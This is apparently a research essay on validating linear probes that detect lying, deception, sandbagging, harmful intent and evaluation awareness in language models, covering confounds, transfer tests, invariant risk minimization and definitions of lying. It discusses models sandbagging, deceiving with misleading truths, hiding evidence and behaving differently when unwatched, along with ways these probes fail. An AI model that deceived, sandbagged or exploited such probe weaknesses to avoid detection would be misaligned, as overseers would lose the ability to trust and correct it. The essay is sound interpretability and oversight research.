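If a random quarter of the labels in each class are wrong, a direction with a true AUROC of 0.95 will have a measured AUROC of 0.725. Random errors can't lower it below 0.5 unless the fractions of wrong labels in the two classes add up to more than 1, so a few bad labels don't explain the reversed sandbagging scores. A different definition of deception could explain them, because it changes the labels systematically.

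### A sequence of checks

A researcher whose balanced direction has failed can test these explanations in order, using the same model and target throughout.

| Check | Result that points away from overcontrol | Result that leaves it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Score the unbalanced direction in the same target | It does as badly or worse | Only the balanced direction fails |
| Refit in the target and compare with a text-only classifier | The refitted probe is also near chance | The refitted probe clearly beats the text-only classifier |
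| Train jointly on several balanced settings, leaving out the target | The joint direction works in the target | The joint direction fails too |
| Change the layer, tokens or fitting method | The same balanced data give a direction that works | The direction fails with every reasonable choice |
| Restore the covariate and change nothing else | The score stays low | The score recovers |

The first check takes the least work and is probably the most useful. If both directions fail equally, balancing didn't cause the failure, and the remaining checks are only needed to find out what did.

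If the refitted probe scores near chance on the target, either the target contains little that a linear direction can detect or its labels are mostly noise. Neither is evidence of overcontrol. If the refitted probe does well but a text-only classifier does just as well, as on HaluEval, the check is inconclusive.

In joint training, the researcher has to balance disobedience in every setting, or the direction will encode it again. If the joint direction then works in the target setting, it can be used to detect the concept there without relying on disobedience. If it fails, balancing may have damaged the concept (overcontrol), or there may be no general direction.

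When changing the layer or tokens, she should choose them without the target's labels and make the same change to the unbalanced direction.

A researcher can restore the covariate, disobedience, by replacing obedient lies and disobedient honest answers with disobedient lies and obedient honest answers in the same format, until disobedience predicts the label as well as it did before balancing. If the transfer score recovers, the loss came from removing disobedience as a predictor. If the score stays low, balancing must have changed something else, such as the range of topics.

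None of these checks can show whether the labels are correct, because each one measures success by agreement with them. Someone has to read a sample of the target data and decide whether the examples labeled as lies are actually lies.

In the two-feature example, suppose the core feature's gap between the classes shrinks from 2 in the source to 0.5 in the target, where the covariate's gap is zero. The balanced direction's AUROC then falls from 0.921 to 0.638. The unbalanced direction scores 0.599 in the target, so balancing helped despite the low score. A direction refit on the target also scores 0.638, so no linear direction could have done better.

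If the covariate's gap is still 2 in the target, the unbalanced direction scores 0.894 and a refit scores 0.928. Restoring the covariate brings the balanced direction back up to 0.894. Balancing has made the direction worse in this target, which is what overcontrol would produce. But the numbers would be the same if a confound had persisted in the target, or if the labelers had taken disobedience as a sign of lying.

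## Does successful transfer show that the confound is gone?

Successful transfer doesn't show that a confound is gone, because the target setting may contain the same confound as the source. Suppose a researcher has balanced her lying dataset for disobedience, and the new direction has an AUROC of 0.95 on agentic transcripts. The direction may track lying, or it may track an unmeasured covariate that accompanies lying in both settings. The score shows only that the direction tracks something that predicts the label in the transcripts.

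### Malicious requests and their vocabulary

Probes for malicious requests classify a prompt as harmful or harmless from a model's activations, often with near-perfect scores on new datasets. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that removing the most predictive words lowered the AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10 on several language models. The paper concludes that the probes rely on keywords instead of intent.

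However, those words may have been the evidence of intent. If we remove "bomb" from "How do I make a bomb?", a human reader sees no sign of malice either. A perfect detector of intent would also fail on the shortened question, and the label "malicious" would arguably be wrong.

Lost evidence alone would leave the AUROC near 0.5, though, so an AUROC below 0.10 means something in the remaining text leads the probe to score malicious prompts lower than benign ones. The deletion itself may have caused this, for example if malicious prompts lost more words and the probe gives short, broken text a low score.

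*The Illusion of Intent* includes a cleaner test, which uses pairs of prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent. These pairs exposed further weaknesses in standard probes. Training on such pairs helped in a small pilot study.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, instead kept the phrasing and made the content harmless, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". They then paraphrased the harmless versions. The table gives accuracies for probes trained on HarmBench and ordinary instructions.

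| Model | Original prompts | Harmless content, same phrasing | Harmless content, new phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

The probes flagged between 63 and 79 percent of the harmless prompts that kept the original phrasing. Missing evidence can't explain this, because a request for bread is complete and plainly harmless. The probes also flagged 40 to 80 percent of harmless questions with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". So the probes seem to use both phrasing and vocabulary. A classifier that counts only words and short phrases was 84 to 100 percent accurate on the original datasets.

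The recovery after paraphrasing is weaker evidence, because it covers only harmless prompts. A probe that classified any unfamiliar phrasing as harmless would score just as well. There is some reason to suspect this, since a Llama 3.1 70B probe trained on a different set of harmful questions detected only 0.5 percent of HarmBench's harmful prompts. Testing the probe on paraphrased harmful prompts as well would show whether it can still detect them.

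Another check is to probe an untrained model. The forum post *harmfulness directions in olmo* reports AUROCs of about 0.9 for harmfulness at the earliest training checkpoints, including some near random initialisation. A model at that stage can't recognise intent, so the probe must be using the words themselves. By contrast, in Bao and colleagues' experiment, randomising the weights brought the AUROC of truth probes close to chance.

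Other results suggest that the activations contain more than keywords. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) fitted directions in 12 models, using 100 examples per class. On average, the directions caught 79.7 percent of harmful prompts while flagging 1 percent of harmless ones. They also worked on three new harm benchmarks and on a control set of difficult harmless prompts. The control set is the more useful test here because the new benchmarks may share vocabulary with the old ones.

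*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports mixed evidence. Probes that monitor a prompt as it arrives often flag harmless expert questions that contain sensitive biological terms. But probes trained on a base model reached AUROCs of up to 0.989 after the model had been fine-tuned to use ciphers that replace individual characters, so the probes can work without a word's usual spelling. However, a model that can read the cipher probably still represents the dangerous word, and the probes may respond to that representation instead of the intent.

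### Who wrote the text?

A detector can also learn to recognise the model that wrote a text. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, by Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, studies detectors of sandbagging. These detectors don't need the tested model's activations because they use text embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from the finished text.

When the evaluation mixed texts from different models, the detector caught 89 percent of the sandbagging (95 percent confidence interval 82 to 94). When all the texts came from one model, it caught 2 percent (0 to 8). It could also tell one model's honest texts from another's with high accuracy, although a deception detector should do no better than chance on that task.

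A deception detector can transfer successfully while still relying on a confound. If one model wrote most of the deceptive texts and another wrote most of the honest ones, in both the training and test data, the detector can do as well by recognising the author as by recognising deception. Testing it on a new topic or task wouldn't expose the problem. Concept directions could have the same problem, because activations also reflect a text's style.

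Sandbagging can be detected despite the 2 percent figure. Lin and colleagues also tried a method that checks a model's consistency across contexts, and it caught 67 percent of the sandbagging at a false-positive rate of 5 percent.

### Three subjects and one template

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) tested whether a deception probe transfers between subjects. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered questions about 12 facts in each of geography, science and history, once honestly and once with a lie. A probe trained on any one subject had an AUROC of 1.000 on each of the other two.

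Luck can't explain the perfect scores, despite the small dataset. A random ranking would perfectly separate 12 lies from 12 honest answers about once in 2.7 million attempts. But every lie followed a role-play prompt that began "Let's play a fiction game", while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. Nyoma warns that the probe may have learned this difference. All three subjects use the same template, so the six perfect scores can't show whether the probe depends on the difference in prompts.

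Nyoma then added a second kind of lie, in which the model has to bluff. To compare different models, Nyoma described each activation by its similarity to the activations for 48 shared prompts. Probes trained on one kind of lie and tested on the other had a mean AUROC of 0.873 within the same model family and 0.821 when the model family also changed. Nyoma concludes that the signal isn't a product of the template. This seems right for the exact wording, but both kinds of prompt still ask for a falsehood, so a direction that represents that request could transfer just as well.

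Length is another possible confound, because the prompts for lies were longer. When Nyoma added filler to the honest prompts, a probe trained on English lies still had an AUROC of 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. Transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 also still worked, at 0.87 to 0.90. But transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. Nyoma couldn't tell whether length had caused the original result or whether the filler affects Phi-3 unusually.

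A steering experiment weakly suggests that the direction represents the fiction game. Adding the direction to the activations behind honest answers didn't produce a plausible lie on any of eight facts. At high strength, it produced what Nyoma calls "fiction-mode text", such as "Snowfall" for Everest. The evidence is weak because a direction from the bluffing prompts didn't produce plausible lies either.

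### Honest replies that look deceptive

The probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had AUROCs of at least 0.96 on insider trading and sandbagging. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested the same probes on replies that contain falsehoods or repeat a lie without the model trying to deceive anyone. These replies all count as honest, so any reply the probes flag is a false positive.

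| Reply | Why it counts as honest | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | The irony is obvious | 87–100% |
| "Wrong answers only" game | The rules ask for a falsehood | 87–100% |
| Recital of a lie | An actor is rehearsing a line | 87–100% |
| Medieval peasant | The character doesn't know better | 4% or 96%, depending on the probe |
| Alien visitor | The character is new to Earth | Below 36% |
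| Paraphrase or translation of a lie | The model is rewriting someone else's words | Below 36% |

The 4 percent for the medieval peasant came from the probe trained on instructions to be honest or deceptive, and the 96 percent came from the probe trained on role-play. Gupta and colleagues infer that the probes detect role-play, false statements or the topic of deception rather than an intent to deceive. The earlier transfer tests couldn't have shown this. In the insider-trading test, for example, the deceptive replies make false claims and the honest ones don't, so a direction for false claims would separate them as well as a direction for intent.

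Some of the low rates are also hard to interpret. One sample reply from the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country, so it contains no falsehood to detect. The sample paraphrase adds remarks about the rewriting, and these may dilute the score because Gupta and colleagues average it over the whole reply.

All the rates depend on the threshold, and Cooney and colleagues found an error in the released code that sets it for these probes. An AUROC comparing recited lies with real ones would not need a threshold. Whether a flag is a false positive also depends on the definition of a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count false answers given in character as lies, so under their definition flagging the peasant's mistakes would be correct.

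### Keeping what stays the same

Statisticians approach the problem more generally by comparing several settings and keeping only the features whose relation to the outcome is the same in all of them. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, collect every model whose predictive accuracy is stable across the settings. The causal model is very likely to be in this collection, because changing the setting doesn't change how the causes produce the outcome. But the collection may also include other models whose accuracy happens to be stable across the available settings.

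This method needs a list of candidate variables, which researchers don't have for pixels or activations. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, therefore learn the features as well. They look for a representation Φ and a classifier w that solve

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), subject to w being an optimal classifier on Φ in every setting e

Here Rₑ is the average error in setting e. The constraint excludes a feature if the best way to use it changes between settings.

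In their first example, X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

σ² is 10 in the first setting and 20 in the second. The best coefficient for predicting Y from X₁ alone is 1 in both settings. The best coefficient for predicting Y from X₂ alone is 0.952 in the first and 0.976 in the second. The method therefore keeps X₁ and discards X₂.

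A transfer test would lead us to choose X₂ instead. If we fit each predictor in the first setting and test it in the second, the mean squared error is about 1 for X₂ and 20 for X₁. X₁ would do better in a setting where σ² was below about 0.9 or where X₂ was held constant.

### Two settings with the same confound

Arjovsky and colleagues also describe a classifier that tells cows from camels. In one country, 80 percent of the cows stand on grass. If there are equal numbers of cows and camels, and 20 percent of the camels are on grass, then an animal on grass is a cow 80 percent of the time. The table shows what a second country can add, assuming the share of camels on grass is always 100 percent minus the share of cows on grass.

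| Cows on grass in the second country | Does the link between grass and cows change? | Accuracy there of the rule "grass means cow" |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | No | 80% |
| 90% | Yes | 90% |
| 50% | Yes | 50% |
| 20% | Yes | 20% |

In the first row, the two countries share the confound completely. The link between grass and cows is as stable as the link between an animal's shape and its species, so neither a transfer test nor an invariance method can identify grass as the confound, even with more photographs from the same two countries.

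In the second row, which is Arjovsky and colleagues' case, an invariance method can detect that the link has changed from 80 to 90 percent, but a transfer score can't, because the rule does better in the second country. The score exposes the rule only when the link disappears or reverses.

### How many settings are enough?

*Invariant Risk Minimization* gives a guarantee for linear problems if there are more than d − r + d/r sufficiently different settings, where d is the number of input dimensions and r is the number the representation keeps. For a single direction in 3,584 dimensions, that is more than 7,000 settings. Arjovsky and colleagues call this result pessimistic and report that two settings were often enough in their experiments.

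*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* gives a sharper condition for linear classification. Invariant risk minimization needs more training settings than there are features whose link to the label varies between settings. Otherwise, its best solution still uses some of those features and has a lower error in the training settings than a predictor that uses only the stable ones.

Unstable features can combine into a stable one. Suppose length and disobedience each have noise of variance 1, and a direction adds them together, ignoring whether a reply is a lie. The numbers below are the gaps between the average lie and the average honest reply.

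| Setting | Length gap | Disobedience gap | Combined gap | AUROC of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.977 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.977 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.977 |
| D | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0.500 |

The gap in each covariate changes between A and B, but the sum of the two gaps stays the same. A direction that adds the covariates would therefore transfer perfectly between A and B, and it would beat a core feature with a gap of 2, which has an AUROC of 0.921. Adding C doesn't help, even though C differs from both A and B, because the two gaps still add up to 4. D reveals the confound because the gaps there don't add up to 4.

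*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) adds that having enough settings doesn't guarantee success. In its example with two binary features, two settings are enough to identify the stable predictors, but a restricted form of invariant risk minimisation still fails because it accepts as invariant some predictors that don't meet the full definition.

Nonlinear problems are harder still. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* constructs a predictor that uses only stable features on almost all the training data but relies on unstable ones in settings far enough from that data. The predictor looks nearly optimal during training, yet its accuracy can be close to zero when the unstable features' correlation with the label reverses. A concept direction is linear in the activations, but the model computes those activations nonlinearly from the text. A covariate that has no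 effect on the score in familiar text could therefore affect it in a very different setting.

These results concern methods that search for a stable predictor among many. Checking one finished direction against one named covariate is easier and may need only a single well-chosen target. The large numbers matter when a researcher wants to claim that no confound of any kind is left.

### Criteria for an informative target

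The suspected covariate should be reversed in the target, because a small remaining confound can go undetected if the covariate is merely uninformative there. In the two-feature example, suppose that incomplete balancing left the direction with weights of 2 on the core feature and 0.5 on the covariate. A clean direction has an AUROC of 0.921. This direction's AUROC is 0.915 where the covariate is uninformative and 0.848 where it is reversed. Given a reasonable number of examples, a researcher could easily mistake the drop to 0.915 for noise, but not the drop to 0.848.

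A researcher who can't build a reversed target can compare two groups that have the same label but differ in the covariate. If the confound is gone, the AUROC for telling the groups apart should be about 0.5. Lin and colleagues did this with honest texts from different models, which requires no examples of deception. Gupta and colleagues similarly recommend writing down two to five other explanations for the expected result, then adding honest examples that share surface features with the deceptive ones.

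Several targets are useful only if they vary independently. The researcher can list the gap in each suspected covariate for every setting, as in the table of length and disobedience, and check that no combination of covariates stays the same across all settings. Nyoma's three subjects would have identical entries there for the role-play template. Splitting one dataset at random also fails to produce different settings. According to Arjovsky and colleagues, splitting it by an arbitrary variable does produce them, but can introduce new spurious correlations.

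Success on one covariate is also weak evidence of success on the others. On Gemma 4, for example, the "Did you lie?" probe passed von Klinski and colleagues' three separate confounder tests but failed when both answers followed the same persona prompt.

The researcher should choose the targets before seeing any results. Suppose a confounded direction has a 20 percent chance of scoring well on any one target. If she tries ten independent targets and reports the best, the chance that at least one scores well is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. She should also fix the layer, the tokens and the score that counts as success in advance, because choosing any of these after seeing results also makes a misleading success more likely.

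The forum post *eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* reports such a test of a direction meant to detect whether a model is being evaluated. Its author chose the layers and the criteria for a verdict before looking at the relevant data. The direction had an AUROC of about 0.99 on new questions in the training format, where differences in format could have helped it, and about 0.81 on new scenarios with matched formats. The author trusts only the lower figure, and compares it with a control level of about 0.64 instead of the usual 0.5.

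## Can transfer show which features are constitutive?

Transfer can show which features help a direction match a given set of labels, but not whether those labels capture the concept. In the simple dataset of lies, every lie is false and every liar intends to mislead. Balancing falsity improves transfer if the target's labels mark deception and worsens it if they mark lying, even on the same transcripts. Transfer still has some bearing on which features belong to a concept, because a good way of sorting cases should help us predict new ones.

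### The argument and its premises

The case for using transfer to identify constitutive features has three premises.

1. Every covariate that balancing removes is either a confound or a constitutive feature.
2. Removing a confound doesn't make a direction worse at recognising new instances of the concept.
3. Removing a constitutive feature does make it worse.

If a balanced direction transfers worse than the unbalanced one, the covariate was not a confound (premise 2), so it must be a constitutive feature (premise 1). If the balanced direction transfers no worse, the covariate was not constitutive (premise 3), so it was a confound. The argument is valid, but all three premises have exceptions.

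Premise 2 fails whenever a confound persists in the target, as disobedience might in the agentic transcripts. It would be much less likely to fail if "new instances" were taken to cover every possible lie, including lies told under orders, but no dataset contains them all. A researcher choosing which missing cases to add has to know already that an obedient lie is a lie.

Premise 3 can fail even if everyone agrees on the definition. Suppose intent to mislead and falsity are each either 0 or 1, which gives four kinds of statement:

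- lies, with both intent and falsity
- misleading truths, with intent but no falsity
- honest mistakes, with falsity but no intent
- honest truths, with neither

Suppose also that lying requires both features, so removing either one from a direction removes part of the concept. The table shows the AUROC for detecting lies, with ties counting as half.

| Statements in the target | Falsity only | Intent only | Intent plus falsity |
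|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds, equally common | 0.833 | 0.833 | 1.0 |
| Lies and misleading truths | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Lies and honest truths | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The second row could be a set of statements by a fraudster who always intends to mislead. Intent is constant there, so a direction that has lost it performs as well as one that has kept it. In the third row, each feature perfectly predicts the other, so losing either one doesn't reduce performance. The ally trials in Jayabahu's game have the same structure, since the true bit always matches the required answer.

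A transfer test can miss the damage even when the overlap is imperfect. If misleading truths make up a share m of the statements that aren't lies, the intent-only direction has an AUROC of 1 − m/2, because it gives misleading truths the same score as lies and ranks all the other statements correctly. At a share of 2 percent, the AUROC is 0.99, which few transfer tests could distinguish from a perfect score.

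### The same transcripts under different labels

So far, the labels have marked lying. A researcher who wants to catch a scheming model might instead label deception, meaning every statement intended to mislead. Someone worried about misinformation might label false content, whatever the speaker intended. The next table applies all three labels to the same target, with the four kinds of statement equally common.

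| What the labels mark | Positive examples | Intent only | Falsity only | Intent plus falsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Lies, misleading truths | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Lying | Lies | 0.833 | 0.833 | 1.0 |
| False content | Lies, honest mistakes | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.875 |

The direction for intent plus falsity gives lies a score of 2, misleading truths and honest mistakes 1, and honest truths 0. Under the deception label, it ranks three of the four kinds of pair correctly and ties on misleading truths against honest mistakes, so its AUROC is 3.5/4, or 0.875. Under the lying label, lies score above everything else, so its AUROC is 1.

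Suppose the researcher balances falsity, and the direction changes from intent plus falsity to intent only. On the same transcripts, this same change raises the AUROC from 0.875 to 1.0 under the deception label, so falsity looks like a confound, but lowers it from 1.0 to 0.833 under the lying label, so falsity looks constitutive.

More data wouldn't settle whether falsity is part of the concept, because the answer depends on the choice of label. Under the deception label, the intent-only direction always does at least as well as the other direction, and under the lying label it never does better. Changing the mix of statements changes the size of these differences but never reverses them. A researcher who chose the lying label had therefore already decided that falsity was part of the concept.

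### Deception without false statements

The choice matters in practice because people can deceive without saying anything false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, gives the example of a Mr. Bronston, who was asked in court whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but it falsely suggested that he had never had a personal account.

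Berger tested whether language models can do the same. For each of 97 questions, the models chose between an honest answer, a lie and a misleading truth. When asked what industry Broadcom operates in, for example, a model could mislead by answering that Broadcom originally manufactured LEDs. Random choice would select the misleading truth about 32 times. When told to deceive without lying, Gemma 2 9B chose it 50 times, and 74 times after seeing two examples. Llama 3.1 8B chose it 34 times without examples and 67 times with them. Mistral 7B chose it 16 and 22 times, and mostly chose the honest answer instead.

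He then tested whether truth probes would flag these answers. He trained the probes on about 6,000 true and false statements, presented either on their own or as answers to questions in a short dialogue. The table shows how often the probes flagged each kind of answer.

| Model and training format | Lies | Misleading truths | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, statements alone | 83.5% | 53.6% | 22.7% |
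| Llama, dialogue | 83.5% | 74.2% | 7.2% |
| Mistral, statements alone | 79.4% | 56.7% | 27.8% |
| Mistral, dialogue | 64.9% | 82.5% | 18.6% |
| Gemma, statements alone | 83.5% | 47.4% | 17.5% |
| Gemma, dialogue | 80.4% | 63.9% | 5.2% |

Probes trained on statements alone flagged lies significantly more often than misleading truths in all three models. Berger concludes that lie detection misses misleading truths and that training on dialogue reduces this problem. But a perfect truth probe would flag none of the misleading truths. If lying is the concept, the additional misleading truths flagged after dialogue training are false positives.

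We can see how much this matters by calculating balanced accuracy from Berger's rates, first counting misleading truths as positives and then as negatives.

| Model | Label: deception (alone → dialogue) | Label: lying (alone → dialogue) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.73 → 0.86 | 0.73 → 0.71 |
| Mistral | 0.70 → 0.78 | 0.69 → 0.57 |
| Gemma | 0.74 → 0.83 | 0.76 → 0.73 |

Dialogue training helps in every model when the target is deception and hurts in every model when the target is lying, though the losses for Llama and Gemma are small enough to be noise with 97 questions. Berger changed the format of the training data rather than balancing a covariate, so this isn't a test of balancing. But it does show, with real probes, that the same answers can make a change in training look helpful or harmful depending on the target.

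The results are weaker evidence about intent. The probes read each answer without the instruction to deceive, so nothing in the text distinguishes a lie from an honest mistake. Berger suggests that the dialogue-trained probes may detect deceptiveness or the purpose of an answer. They may instead have learned to detect whether a reply correctly answers the question, and would then flag "Broadcom originally manufactured LEDs" whether or not it misled anyone. Adding true but irrelevant replies that nobody would find misleading could separate these explanations.

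### What counts as a lie?

No definition of lying is universally accepted, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* notes, so researchers can't simply adopt one from philosophy. The dictionary defines a lie as a false statement made with the intention to deceive, which matches the label that requires both features, but the entry finds numerous problems with this definition. Viebahn's *What does it take to tell a lie?* treats it as an open question whether a lie must be false or only disbelieved by the speaker, and whether it must be intended to deceive.

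Fallis (2009), in *What is Lying?*, drops both requirements. On his definition, you lie if you state something you believe to be false while believing that a conversational norm against doing so is in effect. A man who tells a stranger at a party that he is the Prince of Denmark is lying. An actor who says the same line on stage isn't, because the norm doesn't apply to the performance. A wink can also suspend the norm.

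If Fallis is right, a researcher can safely balance intent, but the norm is constitutive. It would be easy to miss because it is in effect throughout most ordinary question-and-answer data. A direction that didn't track the norm could transfer perfectly between such datasets and still flag actors, much as the probes in Gupta and colleagues' tests flagged players of a "wrong answers only" game.

Fallis designed his definition of lying to include bald-faced lies, which fool nobody and aren't meant to. In one example, a student has openly bragged about cheating, but knows that the dean will punish him only if he confesses. He denies cheating, even though the dean knows he did it. The denial isn't a lie on the traditional definition, because the student doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

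Arico and Fallis, in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, use ordinary speakers' judgments to settle such cases. They describe a 1981 experiment by Coleman and Kay in which people rated short stories from 1 (very sure it isn't a lie) to 7 (very sure it is).

| Statement | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| False, believed false and meant to deceive | 6.96 |
| Lacks the intent to deceive | 4.70 |
| Lacks the belief that it is false | 3.48 |

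These ratings are a problem for premise 1, which says that every covariate is either a confound or constitutive. Removing intent lowers the rating by more than 2 points but leaves it above the midpoint of 4, so intent seems to count toward lying without being necessary for it. Arico and Fallis accept that lying may be a prototype concept, with some cases closer to the typical lie than others, though they think a definition can still capture ordinary usage fairly well.

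A binary label hides how much intent matters. With a cutoff at the midpoint, a bald-faced lie would count fully as a lie, so a direction would not be penalized for ignoring intent in such cases. A researcher could collect ratings for the target examples and check how well a direction's scores follow them. This would give an estimate of how much intent matters rather than a yes-or-no answer, although the estimate would depend on who gave the ratings.

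### Whose belief counts?

Fallis's definition depends on what the speaker believes, but it may be unclear who the speaker is when a language model role-plays. If a model playing a flat-earther generates the sentence "The Earth is flat," the statement contradicts the ordinary assistant's answers but fits the character's beliefs.

Von Klinski and colleagues want to protect users from false content, so they label lies by the assistant's belief, which they call the default belief. They check this belief by asking the assistant each question five times.

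Labels based on the character's belief would reverse the results whenever the two beliefs conflict. The probe that scored 0.976 with true and false answers under a shared persona prompt would then score 0.024. An experimenter who used these labels would conclude that balancing had ruined the probe.

The default-belief label is also redundant with fact in von Klinski and colleagues' data, because they discard every question that the assistant answers wrongly. Discarding these questions makes sense for testing whether a probe can recover knowledge the model has. But the remaining data can't show whether a probe would follow the assistant's belief or the facts if the assistant were mistaken.

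We could try to settle the matter by looking inside the model. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models take on historical characters and used truth probes to score statements those characters would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether exists, which Darwin presumably believed. On the probes' scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. They also challenged the models on false claims and asked questions whose answers depended on those claims. The table gives their results for three kinds of fine-tuning on Llama 3.3 70B.

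| Training | Rise in probe score for false claims | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of the character's answers | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training, a deeper method | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. Sturgeon and colleagues tested it on different claims, including denials of historical atrocities, so the last row isn't a perfect comparison.

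They conclude that role-play is shallow, since prompting and training on a character's answers barely change what the model represents as true. That supports using the assistant's belief for prompted characters. But falsehoods the character would have accepted kept higher scores than other falsehoods on the same topics, so the character's beliefs do have some effect.

The deeper character training is harder to classify. Those models defended the character's claims slightly more often than the misaligned model defended its own, but their probe scores rose less than half as much. They had largely adopted the character's beliefs if belief is defined by behaviour, but mostly hadn't if the probe is right. Using the probe to settle the question would be circular, because its training labels come from ordinary facts and it may have learned only to detect what the assistant would say. Sturgeon and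 colleagues acknowledge that it may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

Training can also make the default-belief label unsuited to its purpose. Suppose fine-tuning makes the ordinary assistant consistently deny an atrocity. The denial is now its default belief, so it isn't a lie under that definition, even though users see the same falsehood that justified the definition. A detector meant to protect users from false content would need labels based on fact.

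### How psychologists validate a measure without a definition

Psychologists have had to measure traits such as anxiety and intelligence without agreed definitions, and their methods offer the best defence of transfer tests. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, call such a trait a construct and propose that it gets its meaning from a nomological network, a system of laws connecting it to other constructs and to things we can observe. Validating a test means checking whether its scores behave as the network predicts.

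Thermometers also show how a measure can become better than the standard it was first checked against. People first judged temperature by touch, and they came to trust a mercury column partly because it roughly matched what they felt. But observers agreed more closely about the mercury than about touch, and the thermometer revealed more regular patterns, such as nearly constant melting points for samples of the same material. Kinetic theory later explained why. The thermometer then replaced touch as the standard, and people no longer reject a reading because the water feels warmer.

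Labels for deception could play the same role as touch. Suppose the labelers count only false statements as deceptive, and a direction for intent matches their labels poorly. Suppose also that the intent direction predicts which agents later delete evidence, change their story under questioning or behave differently when nobody is watching, and a direction for falsity doesn't. The researcher could then reasonably treat the true but misleading statements that the intent direction flags as deception the labelers missed.

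This answers much of the objection that a transfer test presupposes its conclusion. A researcher can record whether an agent deleted a file without deciding whether a lie has to be false. Most of the balancing experiments on truth and deception probes scored directions against labels for the concept itself, so they don't provide this kind of evidence.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned the idea into a practical check. They measure several traits by several methods. Scores for the same trait should agree across methods, and more closely than scores for different traits. In their made-up example, scores for one trait measured by two methods correlate at 0.57. Scores for two different traits correlate at 0.51 when measured by the same method and at 0.22 when measured by different ones. Much of the 0.51 therefore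 comes from the shared method.

For concept directions, the traits could be lying and disobedience, and the methods could be trivia questions and role-play. The researcher would fit a direction for each trait in each setting, score a common set of transcripts with all four directions, and calculate the correlations between the scores. If balancing removed a confound, the lying and disobedience scores should correlate less than before, while scores from the two lying directions should still correlate, and a single AUROC can't show both.

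However, both papers concede that the method needs some prior agreement on the concept. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, A uses "aggressiveness" to mean overt assault, while B also includes repressed hostility. The same evidence can convince B that a test measures aggressiveness and A that it doesn't. Cronbach and Meehl conclude that public validation is impossible unless users accept substantially the same network. The two researchers who label deception and lying are in the same position as A and B.

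Campbell and Fiske similarly say that the distinction between trait and method depends on what the tester wants to measure. For example, a tendency to agree with every question can distort the results of one questionnaire but be what another is designed to measure. They show this with data from an old study of social intelligence and mental alertness, which used tests of memory, comprehension and vocabulary. When they treated social intelligence as the trait and the three kinds of test as methods, they found no sign that social intelligence was separate from mental alertness. When they rearranged the same correlations to treat memory, comprehension and vocabulary as the traits, comprehension and vocabulary showed some validity.

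Another difficulty is that the laws that connect human traits may not hold for language models. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) suggests starting from networks of these laws that psychologists have already established. But *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes cases where such laws fail or even reverse. In simulated versions of Milgram's obedience experiments, models prompted to be highly agreeable disobeyed much earlier than models with no personality prompt. Researchers therefore can't assume that a deceptive model will hide evidence or contradict itself just because human liars often do.

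### Concepts as clusters of properties

The philosopher Richard Boyd's work on natural kinds offers a more ambitious defence. On a popular version of his view, a kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because of some mechanism. A member needn't have every property, which fits the graded ratings for lies. Magnus, in *NK≠HPC*, argues that this popular version differs from Boyd's own account. But Boyd (1991), in *Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, does extend the model of natural kinds to social kinds that matter for explanation or induction.

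If lying or deception is such a kind, there is some reason to count a feature as part of it when that feature supports prediction across many settings. Intent to mislead looks like a good candidate. It would explain why the same agent makes false statements, offers misleading truths and hides evidence. If we know only that a statement is false, we can predict little about what the agent will do next. Success across settings would then be evidence about the kind as well as the labels.

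The cluster view also suggests treating persistent confounds by asking why the features occur together. If disobedience accompanies lying because a researcher used the same template in every dataset, changing the template should separate the two. If false statements and concealment occur together because both serve a goal of misleading someone, removing that goal should reduce both. An experiment that changes the suspected mechanism is therefore more informative than another score on data where the mechanism is unknown.

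But this view doesn't necessarily pick out one correct set of labels. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2015) explain that, for Boyd, the boundaries of kinds depend on human classificatory interests as well as on facts about nature. Intent may support the predictions needed by a team looking for scheming models, while a team correcting misinformation mainly needs to know which statements are false. Grouping by intent and grouping by falsity could both yield legitimate kinds.

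### Stable prediction is not definition

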